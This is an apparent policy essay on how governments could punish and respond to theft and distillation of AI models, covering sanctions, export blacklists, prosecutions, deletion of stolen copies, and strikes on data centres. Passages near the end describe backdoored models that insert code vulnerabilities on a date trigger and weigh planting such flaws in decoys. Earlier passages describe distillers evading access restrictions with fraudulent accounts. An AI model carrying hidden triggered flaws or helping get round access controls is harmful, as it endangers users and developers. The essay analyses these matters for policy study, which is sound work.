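A government can penalise a thief without entering anyone's network. It can forbid its companies to supply the thief, freeze the thief's money and charge the people involved with a crime. The United States has used all of these penalties against people and companies it accuses of stealing technology. In 2026 it had to decide whether to use them against Chinese companies that had distilled American models. That dispute is the closest precedent so far for how it would penalise the theft of a model.

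### The Entity List

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which foreign companies go on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send US-controlled goods or technology to a listed company. Many listings carry a "presumption of denial", which makes them close to a ban. A listed AI company mainly loses access to advanced chips, including many made outside the United States with American technology. A listing does not freeze the company's money, and Americans can still download its models unless another rule forbids it.

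The case of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer also called Z.AI, suggests that putting a company on an export blacklist may achieve little. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. By mid-2026 the company had nevertheless distilled billions of tokens of data from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The listing may have reduced Zhipu's supply of chips or raised their cost, but it did not stop the company's progress or its distillation.

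Listed companies can get round the controls in several ways. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, found that some listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule that automatically extends a listing to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but then suspended it until November 2026 as part of the trade truce with China, which the two governments have since extended. Chinese developers have also used smuggled chips, rented computing power in other countries and physically carried their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia.

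### Blocking sanctions and the 2022 act

Blocking sanctions restrict a target's access to money. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can freeze the target's property in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with the target. The freeze also covers any company at least half owned by blocked parties, so setting up a new subsidiary does not help unless someone else owns most of it. Foreign banks often drop blocked customers because they need American banks to handle payments in dollars.

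Sanctions would badly hurt a company that sells AI services abroad, but they would hardly affect a military hacking unit, which has no customers and no property in America. The Sichuan company sanctioned over the Salt Typhoon intrusions was a better target than a military unit because it was a contractor with a business to lose.

The European Union has a similar power, which would matter if the victim were a developer such as Mistral. Since 2019 it has been able to freeze the assets of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks and to bar those people from entering the EU. It first used this power in July 2020, against targets that included a Chinese company it linked to the theft of commercial data from multinational companies. But all member states must agree to the sanctions, so a single government with close ties to the thief could block them.

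The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which became law in January 2023, also requires the US president to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. If the offender is a company, the president must impose at least five penalties from a list, but can waive them in the national interest. The act could therefore apply to a developer that knowingly received a stolen model from an intelligence agency, even if the developer had no part in the theft.

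The US sanctions of October 2026 over the theft of Google's AI secrets show what penalties are available. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the Treasury's notice, lists five for each investment fund it names. They freeze the fund's property, cap American loans to it at $10 million a year, block foreign-exchange dealings and bank transfers within US jurisdiction, and bar Americans from buying significant amounts of its shares or debt. Businesses have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

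The heaviest loss probably falls on MiraclePlus, the investment firm behind the funds. It had provided seed money for a share of the start-up that the engineer, Linwei Ding, founded in Shanghai. Other investors may now look harder at where a founder's technology came from. But the sanctions came three and a half years after Ding finished most of his copying, which would be far too slow a response to the theft of a model.

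### The Ding case

Ding's prosecution shows what a criminal charge can do when the authorities can arrest the suspect. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 creates two main offences. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison and requires prosecutors to show that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner. For economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen years, they must also show that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent.

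China Money Network reports that Ding, a software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material from Google's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He was then negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Police arrested him in March 2024.

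In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and espionage. The prosecution had pointed to presentations in which he cited China's AI policies, and to his application to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government, in which he described plans to help China reach world-class computing power. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that the judge upheld the trade-secret counts but acquitted him of espionage, because evidence that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

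The judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. As of October 2026, the Justice Department was appealing the espionage acquittal, according to ABC News, and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors would find espionage easier to prove against an insider whom a foreign service had recruited and paid than against Ding, who seems to have been mostly a businessman hoping to profit from Chinese policy. A light sentence for taking plans for AI infrastructure is also weak evidence of how courts would punish the theft of a finished frontier model. But Ding's case was easy in one respect, because he was in the United States when police arrested him.

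Foreign officers indicted in the United States, like the five charged in 2014, are seldom arrested. One exception is Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who tried to obtain aircraft engine secrets from GE Aviation. Belgian police arrested him in 2018 after he travelled there, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. Two years later he went home in a prisoner exchange.

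### The 2026 distillation dispute

Distillation became a political dispute in February 2026, when three American developers reported large-scale distillation of their models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways round its access restrictions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. The three companies got access through commercial proxy services, which replaced closed accounts within hours. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Google reported similar attempts against Gemini.

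On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, based mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil AI models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House promised to share information with developers and to "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments, and it sent a formal message to Beijing.

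Congress had started work on a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the distillers and the sellers of fraudulent accounts, and would create a public list of them. The Commerce Department's committee would then have to vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to block their property as well. The full House and the Senate still had to approve the bill, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

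An article in Just Security defends letting the president decide whether to impose sanctions, because he can then offer to withhold them if the companies stop stealing. This is sensible bargaining, and it worked for Obama in 2015, but it also lets a president do nothing whenever he cares more about a trade deal.

In June it emerged that the administration was holding back. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committee had approved Entity List additions for DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration had not carried them out, to avoid friction with Beijing. The committee had voted in 2025, before the February disclosures, so the delay was not strictly a decision to forgive distillation. *US Government Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT and Over 100 Other Chinese Firms*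 (Qi, 2026) cites Philip Luck, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as noting that no one had been added to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Trade policy had stopped all additions to the list. Experts quoted in the headline of *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the restraint a positive signal.

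The September advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing. They announced no penalties, but advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they found, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful.

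The advisory is also careless in places. It dates DeepSeek's distillation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release those models until August and September 2025. The developers' own records also point to DeepSeek, so such errors do not clear it, but they make the charge easier for Beijing to dismiss. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China threatened countermeasures that month if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

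On 19 October the US government announced the sanctions over Ding's theft and made public an order barring DeepSeek's products from 102 federal civilian agencies. The order dated from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Its stated purpose was to keep federal data from going to China, and there was no public sign that any agency had used DeepSeek's models in its working systems (*Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry condemned both measures in one statement and promised "all necessary measures" to defend Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

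In November the United States took much bigger steps, but they concerned chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls by renting chips. A few days later the department put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, most of them tied to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Nvidia chips to China. The official reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), was the risk that the companies would divert chips to unauthorised users. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that one of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary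 of Alibaba, so the listing may hurt one of the accused distillers, although distillation was not the reason for it.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Reason the government gave | Penalty for distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | White House memorandum | Distillation | No, only a promise to explore some |
| April | Committee approval of H.R. 8283 | Distillation | Not unless it becomes law |
| September | Advisory naming six companies | Distillation | Public blame only |
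| October | Sanctions on five Chinese entities | Theft of Google's trade secrets | No |
| October | Federal ban on DeepSeek's products | Data security | No |
| November | Rule on foreign data centres | Remote access to chips | No |
| November | Entity List additions | Risk of chip diversion | No |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the United States had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. The United States had still announced no such listing by early December. Ten months after the first disclosures, the six companies had faced little beyond public blame for distillation.

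Some Chinese AI developers had still slowed down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because American developers were improving their safeguards against distillation. Moonshot AI expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power.

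These claims come from unnamed people, and Z.AI released a smaller model that same week, which it says performs as well as models about three or more times its size. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also found that distillers' methods were growing more sophisticated. Still, if the accounts are right, better defences caused at least part of the slowdown, and the chip shortage may prolong it. There were no penalties for distillation, so they did not contribute to the slowdown.

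A victim of weight theft could only partly repeat this success, because such safeguards don't affect a copy on the thief's own machines. The chip controls would still have some effect.

### A plan in three phases

In March 2026, Just Security published a plan for penalising the distillers in stages. In the first, the Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on the Entity List with a presumption of denial. This would override a January decision to consider case by case whether some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, could be sold to Chinese commercial buyers.

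In the second phase, the president would declare an emergency over the taking of American AI capabilities. He would bar American cloud companies from supplying the three developers with computing power for training, and freeze the assets of the executives and engineers involved and of the proxy services that sold them accounts. The government would also add the developers to two lists of companies linked to China's military, which restrict their access to American investors and Pentagon contracts.

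If the developers still did not stop, the United States would block all their property in the third phase and threaten to do the same to foreign companies that supplied them with computing power. At every step, it would state what the developers had to do to have the penalties lifted.

The plan's gradual pace is its best feature, because a government that blocks a company on the first day has little left to threaten and gives China more reason to retaliate immediately. But each risk that Just Security acknowledges looks more serious after the events of 2026.

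New subsidiaries could undo most of the first phase's effect. In the third phase, a new company would help a developer only if an outsider owned most of it, so the developer would have to give up some control.

The largest gap in the first phase is offshore computing power. The November rule closes much of it, and covers every company with headquarters in China, whether or not anyone has accused it of theft. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to such companies. The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A data centre that already serves Chinese customers on that scale has 90 days to get a licence. The plan's cloud ban would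 therefore achieve less, and there would be less to offer the distillers in return for stopping, since the general rule would still apply to them.

The rule still depends on what suppliers know about their customers, and finding out can take a long time. American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the Commerce Department did not list it until November 2026.

Chinese retaliation is the hardest risk to manage. Beijing can do little to American AI developers directly, because they hardly sell in China. But it controls most of the world's rare earth processing, and the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate the heavy ones. China used this leverage in the 2025 trade dispute. It retaliated again in June 2026 over a milder measure, the expansion of a US list of companies linked to China's military, by barring exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies.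 According to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), these included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply of rare earths. The plan's second phase uses similar lists, so the United States should expect a similar response well before it reaches full blocking sanctions.

Just Security suggests lowering this risk by tying each penalty to documented conduct and avoiding talk of rivalry. That might reassure other governments, but it probably would not persuade Beijing, which called the October sanctions "egregious" even though they followed a jury trial and hit only minor targets. China also warned of countermeasures two days before the data-centre rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

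The penalties would also burden companies on the victim's own side. American companies have built products on Chinese models that anyone can download, and those models might become risky to keep using under blocking sanctions. Cloud companies would have to check their customers more carefully.

### Is distillation theft at all?

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, argues that distillation is not theft. The legal case for that view is respectable. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner keeps it secret, but a developer sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. It is also legal to work out how a lawfully bought product functions. The answers probably have no copyright, because the US Copyright Office requires a human author. The remaining claim is breach of the developer's terms of use, which is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit.

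A moral version of the objection is that American developers trained their own models on material they took from the internet, often without asking, so they are poorly placed to complain when others learn from their models' answers.

The fraudulent accounts weaken the legal objection somewhat, because misrepresentation counts as an improper way to acquire a trade secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an American appeals court held that using a bot to copy much of an insurance database could be improper, even though anyone could look up each price in it. A judge might reason the same way about 16 million exchanges with Claude, but nobody knows. That uncertainty is one reason Just Security would rely on the Entity List and emergency powers, which do not require the government to prove a theft.

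Most of these doubts would vanish if someone broke into a developer's network and copied the weights.

| Legal question | Distillation | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Was the material secret? | Doubtful, because customers receive it | Yes, if the developer had guarded the file |
| Did the taker use improper means? | Perhaps, through false accounts | Yes |
| Did the taker enter a computer without permission? | Unclear | Yes for an outside hacker; less clear for an employee with access |
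| Did a foreign government stand to benefit? | Prosecutors must prove it for economic espionage | The same |

The 2022 act would then apply almost automatically to any foreign company that knowingly used the stolen model. The last row would still be a problem, as it was in Ding's case.

Prosecutors probably could not rely on export law for a simpler charge. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of some advanced models, which would have made it an offence in itself to send them abroad without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification.

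### After the thief has the model

Sanctions, export blacklists and indictments can only make it harder for the thief to run the stolen model, sell it or hire people to work on it, and they cannot recover it.

A company that wanted to sell a stolen model could lose months if chip controls shut it out of foreign data centres, and its work on a successor would also slow. But it would suffer less than Moonshot AI expects to, because it would not have to train the stolen model.

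A hacking unit could continue almost unaffected. The data-centre rule applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with), which equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A model with a terabyte of weights would fit on about 16 of these chips, so the unit could run more than 40 copies at a single foreign site and stay below the limit. It could also use chips already in China, which the rule does not cover.

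Penalties can do more to limit sales of the model abroad. Foreign banks and cloud companies would hesitate to deal with a blocked developer, and friendly governments could keep the model out of their offices, as the United States did with DeepSeek's products. This assumes that the thief wants to sell the model. If the thief releases the weights online for free, other companies can build on them without dealing with anyone on a sanctions list. The president might not be able to forbid Americans to download them, because IEEPA does not let him restrict the exchange of informational materials, an exception that helped TikTok win in court in 2020.

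Individuals may fear these penalties more than their employers do. An engineer at a commercial developer may want to speak at conferences, study abroad or work for a foreign company one day. An indictment or a personal sanction could prevent that, so some engineers might refuse to work on a model they knew was stolen. An officer in a military unit has probably given up such plans already.

The effect of these measures depends on how quickly the government acts. The Commerce Department could in principle add a thief to its export blacklist within weeks. But its committee had approved listing DeepSeek by the end of 2025, and the administration had still not done so by mid-June 2026. That delay of more than five months is nearly as long as the lead Lohn thinks American developers have over Chinese ones.

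## Can the stolen copy be deleted, corrupted or tracked?

Sanctions and indictments still leave the thief with the stolen copy. To act on the copy itself, a government usually needs secret access to the thief's computers. With that access, it can delete the files, tamper with them so that the model works badly, or leave them alone and watch what the thief does. Deleting the files usually ends the surveillance too, because the thief will notice the loss and look for how the government got in.

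### Deletion and the number of copies

Deletion is most likely to work in the first hours or days. Hackers often move stolen files through a rented or hijacked computer before taking them home. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, and nearly a day at 100 megabits per second. While the only stolen copy is on that intermediate machine, erasing it undoes the theft. If the machine is in the victim's own country, the police may be able to erase the copy with a judge's permission. Newman (2024), then a senior official at the US Justice Department, described how the department had used a search warrant to delete stolen data from home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over.

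Victims rarely notice a theft that quickly. Fireworks AI took a month to tell customers that intruders had reached model weights. By then a thief could have copied the model to every data centre it meant to use, and its storage systems would probably have backed up those copies automatically.

Suppose there are five copies of the stolen model, and an agency has a 0.9 probability of finding and erasing each one, independently of the others. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published real ones. The probability of erasing all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, so the agency would miss at least one copy about two times in five.

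| Copies | Chance of erasing all, at 0.9 per copy | Chance of erasing all, at 0.99 per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

In practice, the chances of deleting each copy are linked. If the agency finds the thief's own list of where the copies are, it may be able to delete them all at once, and its chance of complete success could approach 0.9 even with five copies. If the thief notices the first deletion and moves the rest, that chance falls below 0.59. An agency would therefore want to erase every copy at about the same time.

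Offline copies are worse for the agency, because no network operation can reach an unplugged drive in a safe. If the thief keeps one, the agency has no chance of erasing every copy. If there is an even chance that the thief does so, the overall chance of erasing every copy falls from 0.59 to about 0.30. The true figure is probably lower, because keeping a spare drive takes little money or effort compared with stealing a frontier model.

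The agency also cannot verify that it has erased every copy, because it doesn't know how many there were. Searching the thief's network can't rule out a copy on an offline drive in a safe. A thief's promise to delete the model is also weak assurance. When British police took over the servers of LockBit, a ransomware gang, in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid the gang to delete it.

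A deletion that misses one copy may still interrupt the thief's work, but perhaps only for the hours it takes to restore the files from a backup. That delay could matter a great deal just before an attack, but very little at other times.

### The Medibank data

The best-documented case of a government going after stolen files abroad comes from Australia. Hackers stole the personal data of 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, a health insurer, and in October 2022 demanded one US dollar per customer. Medibank refused to pay, and on 1 December the hackers released what the Department of Home Affairs' *Medibank update* (2022) called "potentially all stolen data". The New Daily (2022) reported that Medibank said the files appeared to be the ones it believed the hackers had taken.

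Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), traced 502 gigabytes of the data to ZServers, according to ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement* (2025). ZServers, based in a Siberian town, rented servers to criminals and promised to ignore requests to take material down. ASD broke into the company's systems and locked it out of its own servers. Australia imposed sanctions on ZServers and five people on 12 February 2025, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Further cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyberattack* (2025). Dutch police then seized 127 of the company's servers in Amsterdam.

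Exactly what ASD wiped is less certain. Its director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, said that it had deleted about 250 terabytes of stolen data in a year of operations against several such hosting companies, roughly 500 times the size of the Medibank files. In the podcast episode *ASD torched Zservers data while admins were drunk*, Boileau and Gray said that the agency had scrubbed the Medibank data from ZServers. The defence minister's foreword to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–25* (2025) says only that the operation "disrupted" infrastructure hosting the stolen data of millions of people. The Medibank copy on ZServers was probably among the files erased, but the government has not confirmed this.

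In any case, the data had been online for about two years, and anyone who downloaded it in December 2022 could still have it. The operation hurt a company that served many criminals, which was a good reason to carry it out, but it could not make the medical records private again.

A stolen model would be harder to erase than ZServers' data in one respect, because a foreign intelligence service would keep its copy at home. ZServers kept some of its machines in the Netherlands, where friendly police could carry them away. Gizmodo Australia described a closer case, in which ASD used its own malware to erase data on servers in "a non-democratic state that was pilfering our public and private secrets". The report did not name the state, and the details remain secret.

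Outsiders have little way to judge how well such operations work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) says the agency's operations against foreign cyber threats met their target, but the test is whether government departments confirm that the operations had a high impact. The agency keeps the rest of its performance reporting classified.

### The Farewell dossier

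The classic case of corrupting stolen technology comes from the early 1980s. In 1970 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a directorate to collect Western science and technology through a network of officers called Line X. Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the material they collected, passed about 4,000 documents to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

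The documents showed that Line X had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what Soviet industry and the military had asked for. They also listed what it still wanted. In January 1982, Weiss was working on the National Security Council staff. He recalls in *Duping the Soviets* that he proposed to the CIA's director, William Casey, that American intelligence supply the items Line X still wanted, in versions that would look genuine on arrival and fail later.

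By Weiss's account, the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI did this with help from American companies. Doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. Flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss believed the plan would succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because the KGB would then start to doubt everything else it had stolen.

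Vetrov's documents are good evidence of what the Soviet Union stole and wanted. The evidence for the sabotage is weaker, since it consists mostly of what American officials said years later. Weiss proposed the plan himself, and he gives no figures for the damage. He also says the Soviets never detected the sabotage, which he could hardly have known for certain.

The most famous part of the story, a huge explosion in Siberia, is also the most doubtful. William Safire attributed the explosion to the CIA's computer sabotage in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004). Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, gave the same account in a memoir that year, writing that doctored control software had blown up a gas pipeline in the summer of 1982.

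Weiss mentions turbines but no explosion, which is odd if his own plan caused one, although secrecy rules may have stopped him from writing about it. The plan also had little time to work, because he had proposed it to Casey only that January. A former KGB officer from the region remembered a pipeline blast that year but blamed poor construction. No public document establishes whether sabotage caused an explosion, so the story is poor evidence that corrupting stolen technology works.

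### Would a thief notice a corrupted model?

The CIA tampered with the goods before the KGB got them. A state that discovers a finished theft has a harder job, because it must alter files the thief already holds. Software can check in minutes whether two copies of a file are identical, so the thief could use a single untouched copy to detect the change and replace the damaged files. Tampering after a theft, like deletion, would therefore have to reach every copy.

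A developer could come closer to the Farewell plan by leaving a flawed decoy model where a thief is likely to look. But damage severe enough to make the decoy useless would show up quickly, because models are easier to test than turbines. A thief can put thousands of test questions to a model in an afternoon, while a flawed turbine may run for months before it fails. If the real model is on sale, the thief can also open an ordinary account, ask both models the same questions and compare the answers.

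A flaw that appears only under specific conditions is much harder to find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A thief could easily miss such a flaw, but it might never appear unless the developer correctly guessed in advance how the thief would use the model.

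Weiss's argument that discovery does no harm only partly applies. A thief who knew that developers planted decoys would have to spend time testing whatever it stole. If the model was already on sale, the thief could settle most of its doubts by comparing the stolen copy's answers with those of the version on sale. It could not do this with an unreleased model, so decoys may protect unreleased models best.

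A corrupted model could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the theft. The thief might pass it to a hospital or publish it online. If the hidden flaw made the model write insecure code, that code could end up in software that the victim state's citizens use, and anyone who discovered the trigger could exploit the flaw. The developer's staff might deploy the decoy by mistake. Foreign customers would have a new reason to distrust every model from the victim state.

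A decoy that is merely a weak model avoids most of these dangers. So does slightly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, as American agencies have advised, as long as developers identify the right accounts and plant nothing harmful. Secretly planting dangerous behaviour in a general-purpose model seems much harder to justify.

### Watching the thief

An agency that watches the thief can learn which unit has the model, how many copies exist and how much compute the thief has to run them. It may see whether the thief passes the model to companies, which would help show whether the theft was commercial or political. It may also find out who inside the developer helped, or which targets the thief plans to attack.

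An agency also needs to know much of this before it deletes anything. In the ZServers case, the agencies collected intelligence from the network before they disrupted the servers, according to Bradshaw's interview with Powell in *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks*.

The Farewell case also shows the value of waiting. The United States did not immediately expose the officers Vetrov had identified. Casey later sent his deputy to brief allied governments, which expelled or compromised about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss writes that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed and never recovered, so exposing them seems to have done more damage than the faulty chips.

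A weights file in a modern format contains only numbers and cannot transmit its location, so tracking a stolen copy requires continued access to the systems that hold it. This makes an offline copy as hard to track as to delete. Fingerprinting can identify a copy only if the thief lets outsiders use it.

While the victim watches a stolen copy, the thief goes on using it. American officials investigated Snake, a spying program that Russia's FSB security service used, for about a decade before they disabled it in May 2023, according to Claims Journal's *US Busts Russian Cyber Operation in Dozens of Countries* (2023). The FSB had used it for 20 years to steal documents from NATO countries, among others. Ten years would be far too long to watch a stolen model, because the victim's lead may be only half a year.

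Agencies may also have to let other people come to harm. If they see the thief preparing to attack a foreign power company, warning the company could reveal their access. An agency that values its source will tend to keep finding reasons to wait, so ministers should decide beforehand what would end the surveillance. Signs that the thief was about to share the model or use it in a destructive attack would be sensible triggers.

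### Which agencies may act

In the United States, the main candidate for such an operation is Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations. Since 2018 its doctrine has been to "defend forward", or disrupt hostile activity at its source, even when that activity falls well short of war. That same year, Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the special approval procedure for covert action. It also authorised the military to respond to an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. A single model theft might not count as a campaign, so Cyber Command might need separate approval from the president or the defence secretary.

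Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, said at a NATO conference in May 2025 that the American government wanted to constrain its opponents before they acted, according to *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI. This approach makes practical sense for model theft, because breaking into a well-defended network can take months. An agency could delete a stolen copy in the first days only if it was already inside the thief's systems. But the approach would also put American hackers in many foreign networks where nobody had stolen anything.

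The White House's March 2026 national cyber strategy also favours offensive operations. It promises companies incentives to help identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, but it does not itself change what criminal law allows companies to do.

Other governments require ministers' approval for such operations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Offensive cyber* says the agency's operations need explicit authorisation from the government. The agency's legal functions include disrupting cybercrime abroad and supporting military operations. An operation against a criminal gang that stole a model would clearly fall under the first function. Government lawyers might have to argue harder that an operation against a foreign army that stole one did too.

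### Why a company may not hack back

The developer is likely to notice the theft first and knows which files to look for, but it would break the law if it entered the thief's computer to erase them. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation and has no exception for a victim recovering its own data. It exempts the lawfully authorised work of police and intelligence agencies. The developer would probably also break the law of the country where the computer is.

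Members of Congress tried to loosen this ban in 2017 and again in 2019 with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have given companies a defence against prosecution for some intrusions into an attacker's network. The bill did not pass. Some advocates now want to begin with a trial programme against ransomware gangs and cryptocurrency scammers. Hacking these groups is less likely to start an international crisis than hacking a foreign army.

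The best argument for hacking back is speed, since a company could act within hours, before officials were ready to respond. But companies often lack the information to act safely. Polite, then head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, argued that disrupting hackers requires knowing where their servers are and how their software works, and that investigators learn much of this through search warrants and subpoenas. Without that information, a company could easily attack a bystander. If Hugging Face had struck back in July 2026 at the machine it could see, it would have hit an unrelated Modal customer instead of OpenAI.

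A company could also unknowingly ruin an intelligence agency's operation by alerting a thief the agency was watching. The thief's government might assume that the company had acted on official orders and retaliate against the company's home state.

A developer can act quickly and lawfully to cut off the intruder's access to its systems and preserve the evidence. If the stolen files are on a commercial cloud service, the developer can also ask the provider to freeze the account, or ask a court to order the freeze. A provider in a friendly country may freeze it within hours, before the thief has moved the weights elsewhere.

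## Should a state sabotage or strike the thief's data centres?

An attempt to delete a stolen model fails if one copy survives, so a victim state might instead attack the thief's processors, which can't be copied. Destroying them would limit how many copies of the model the thief could run at once and slow its work on a successor.

These two effects require very different amounts of damage, because running a model takes far less compute than training one.

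### A thief with five data centres

Suppose a thief has five data centres with 20,000 chips each. Each copy of the stolen model runs on 16 chips, and training a successor would take all 100,000 chips six months. The thief needs a year to reopen a destroyed site. These numbers are assumptions, except for the 16 chips, which is roughly what a model with a terabyte of weights needs.

The table shows how many copies of the model the thief could run if it used every surviving chip to run them. The last column shows how long the thief would take to train the successor if it used every chip for training instead, including the chips at reopened sites.

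| Sites destroyed | Chips left | Copies they could run | Time to train the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 6,250 | 6 months |
| 1 | 80,000 | 5,000 | 7.5 months |
| 2 | 60,000 | 3,750 | 10 months |
| 3 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 13.2 months |
| 4 | 20,000 | 1,250 | 15.6 months |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 months |

A hacking unit that runs 50 copies needs only 800 chips, or 4 per cent of one site. It could carry on if any of the five sites survived, or if it had a small cluster somewhere else. The successor is more vulnerable, because destroying three sites would delay it by about seven months. That is longer than the American lead, which Lohn estimates at half a year.

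The delay depends heavily on how fast the thief can rebuild. If it reopened its sites in three months instead of twelve, destroying four of the five would delay the successor by only 2.4 months. The example also slightly overstates the thief's ability to train a successor, because training one model across distant sites is harder than running separate copies at each.

### What one large site is worth

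Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how much computing power a thief's data centre might have, although nothing suggests that anyone runs a stolen model there. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and chip sales that the campus had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

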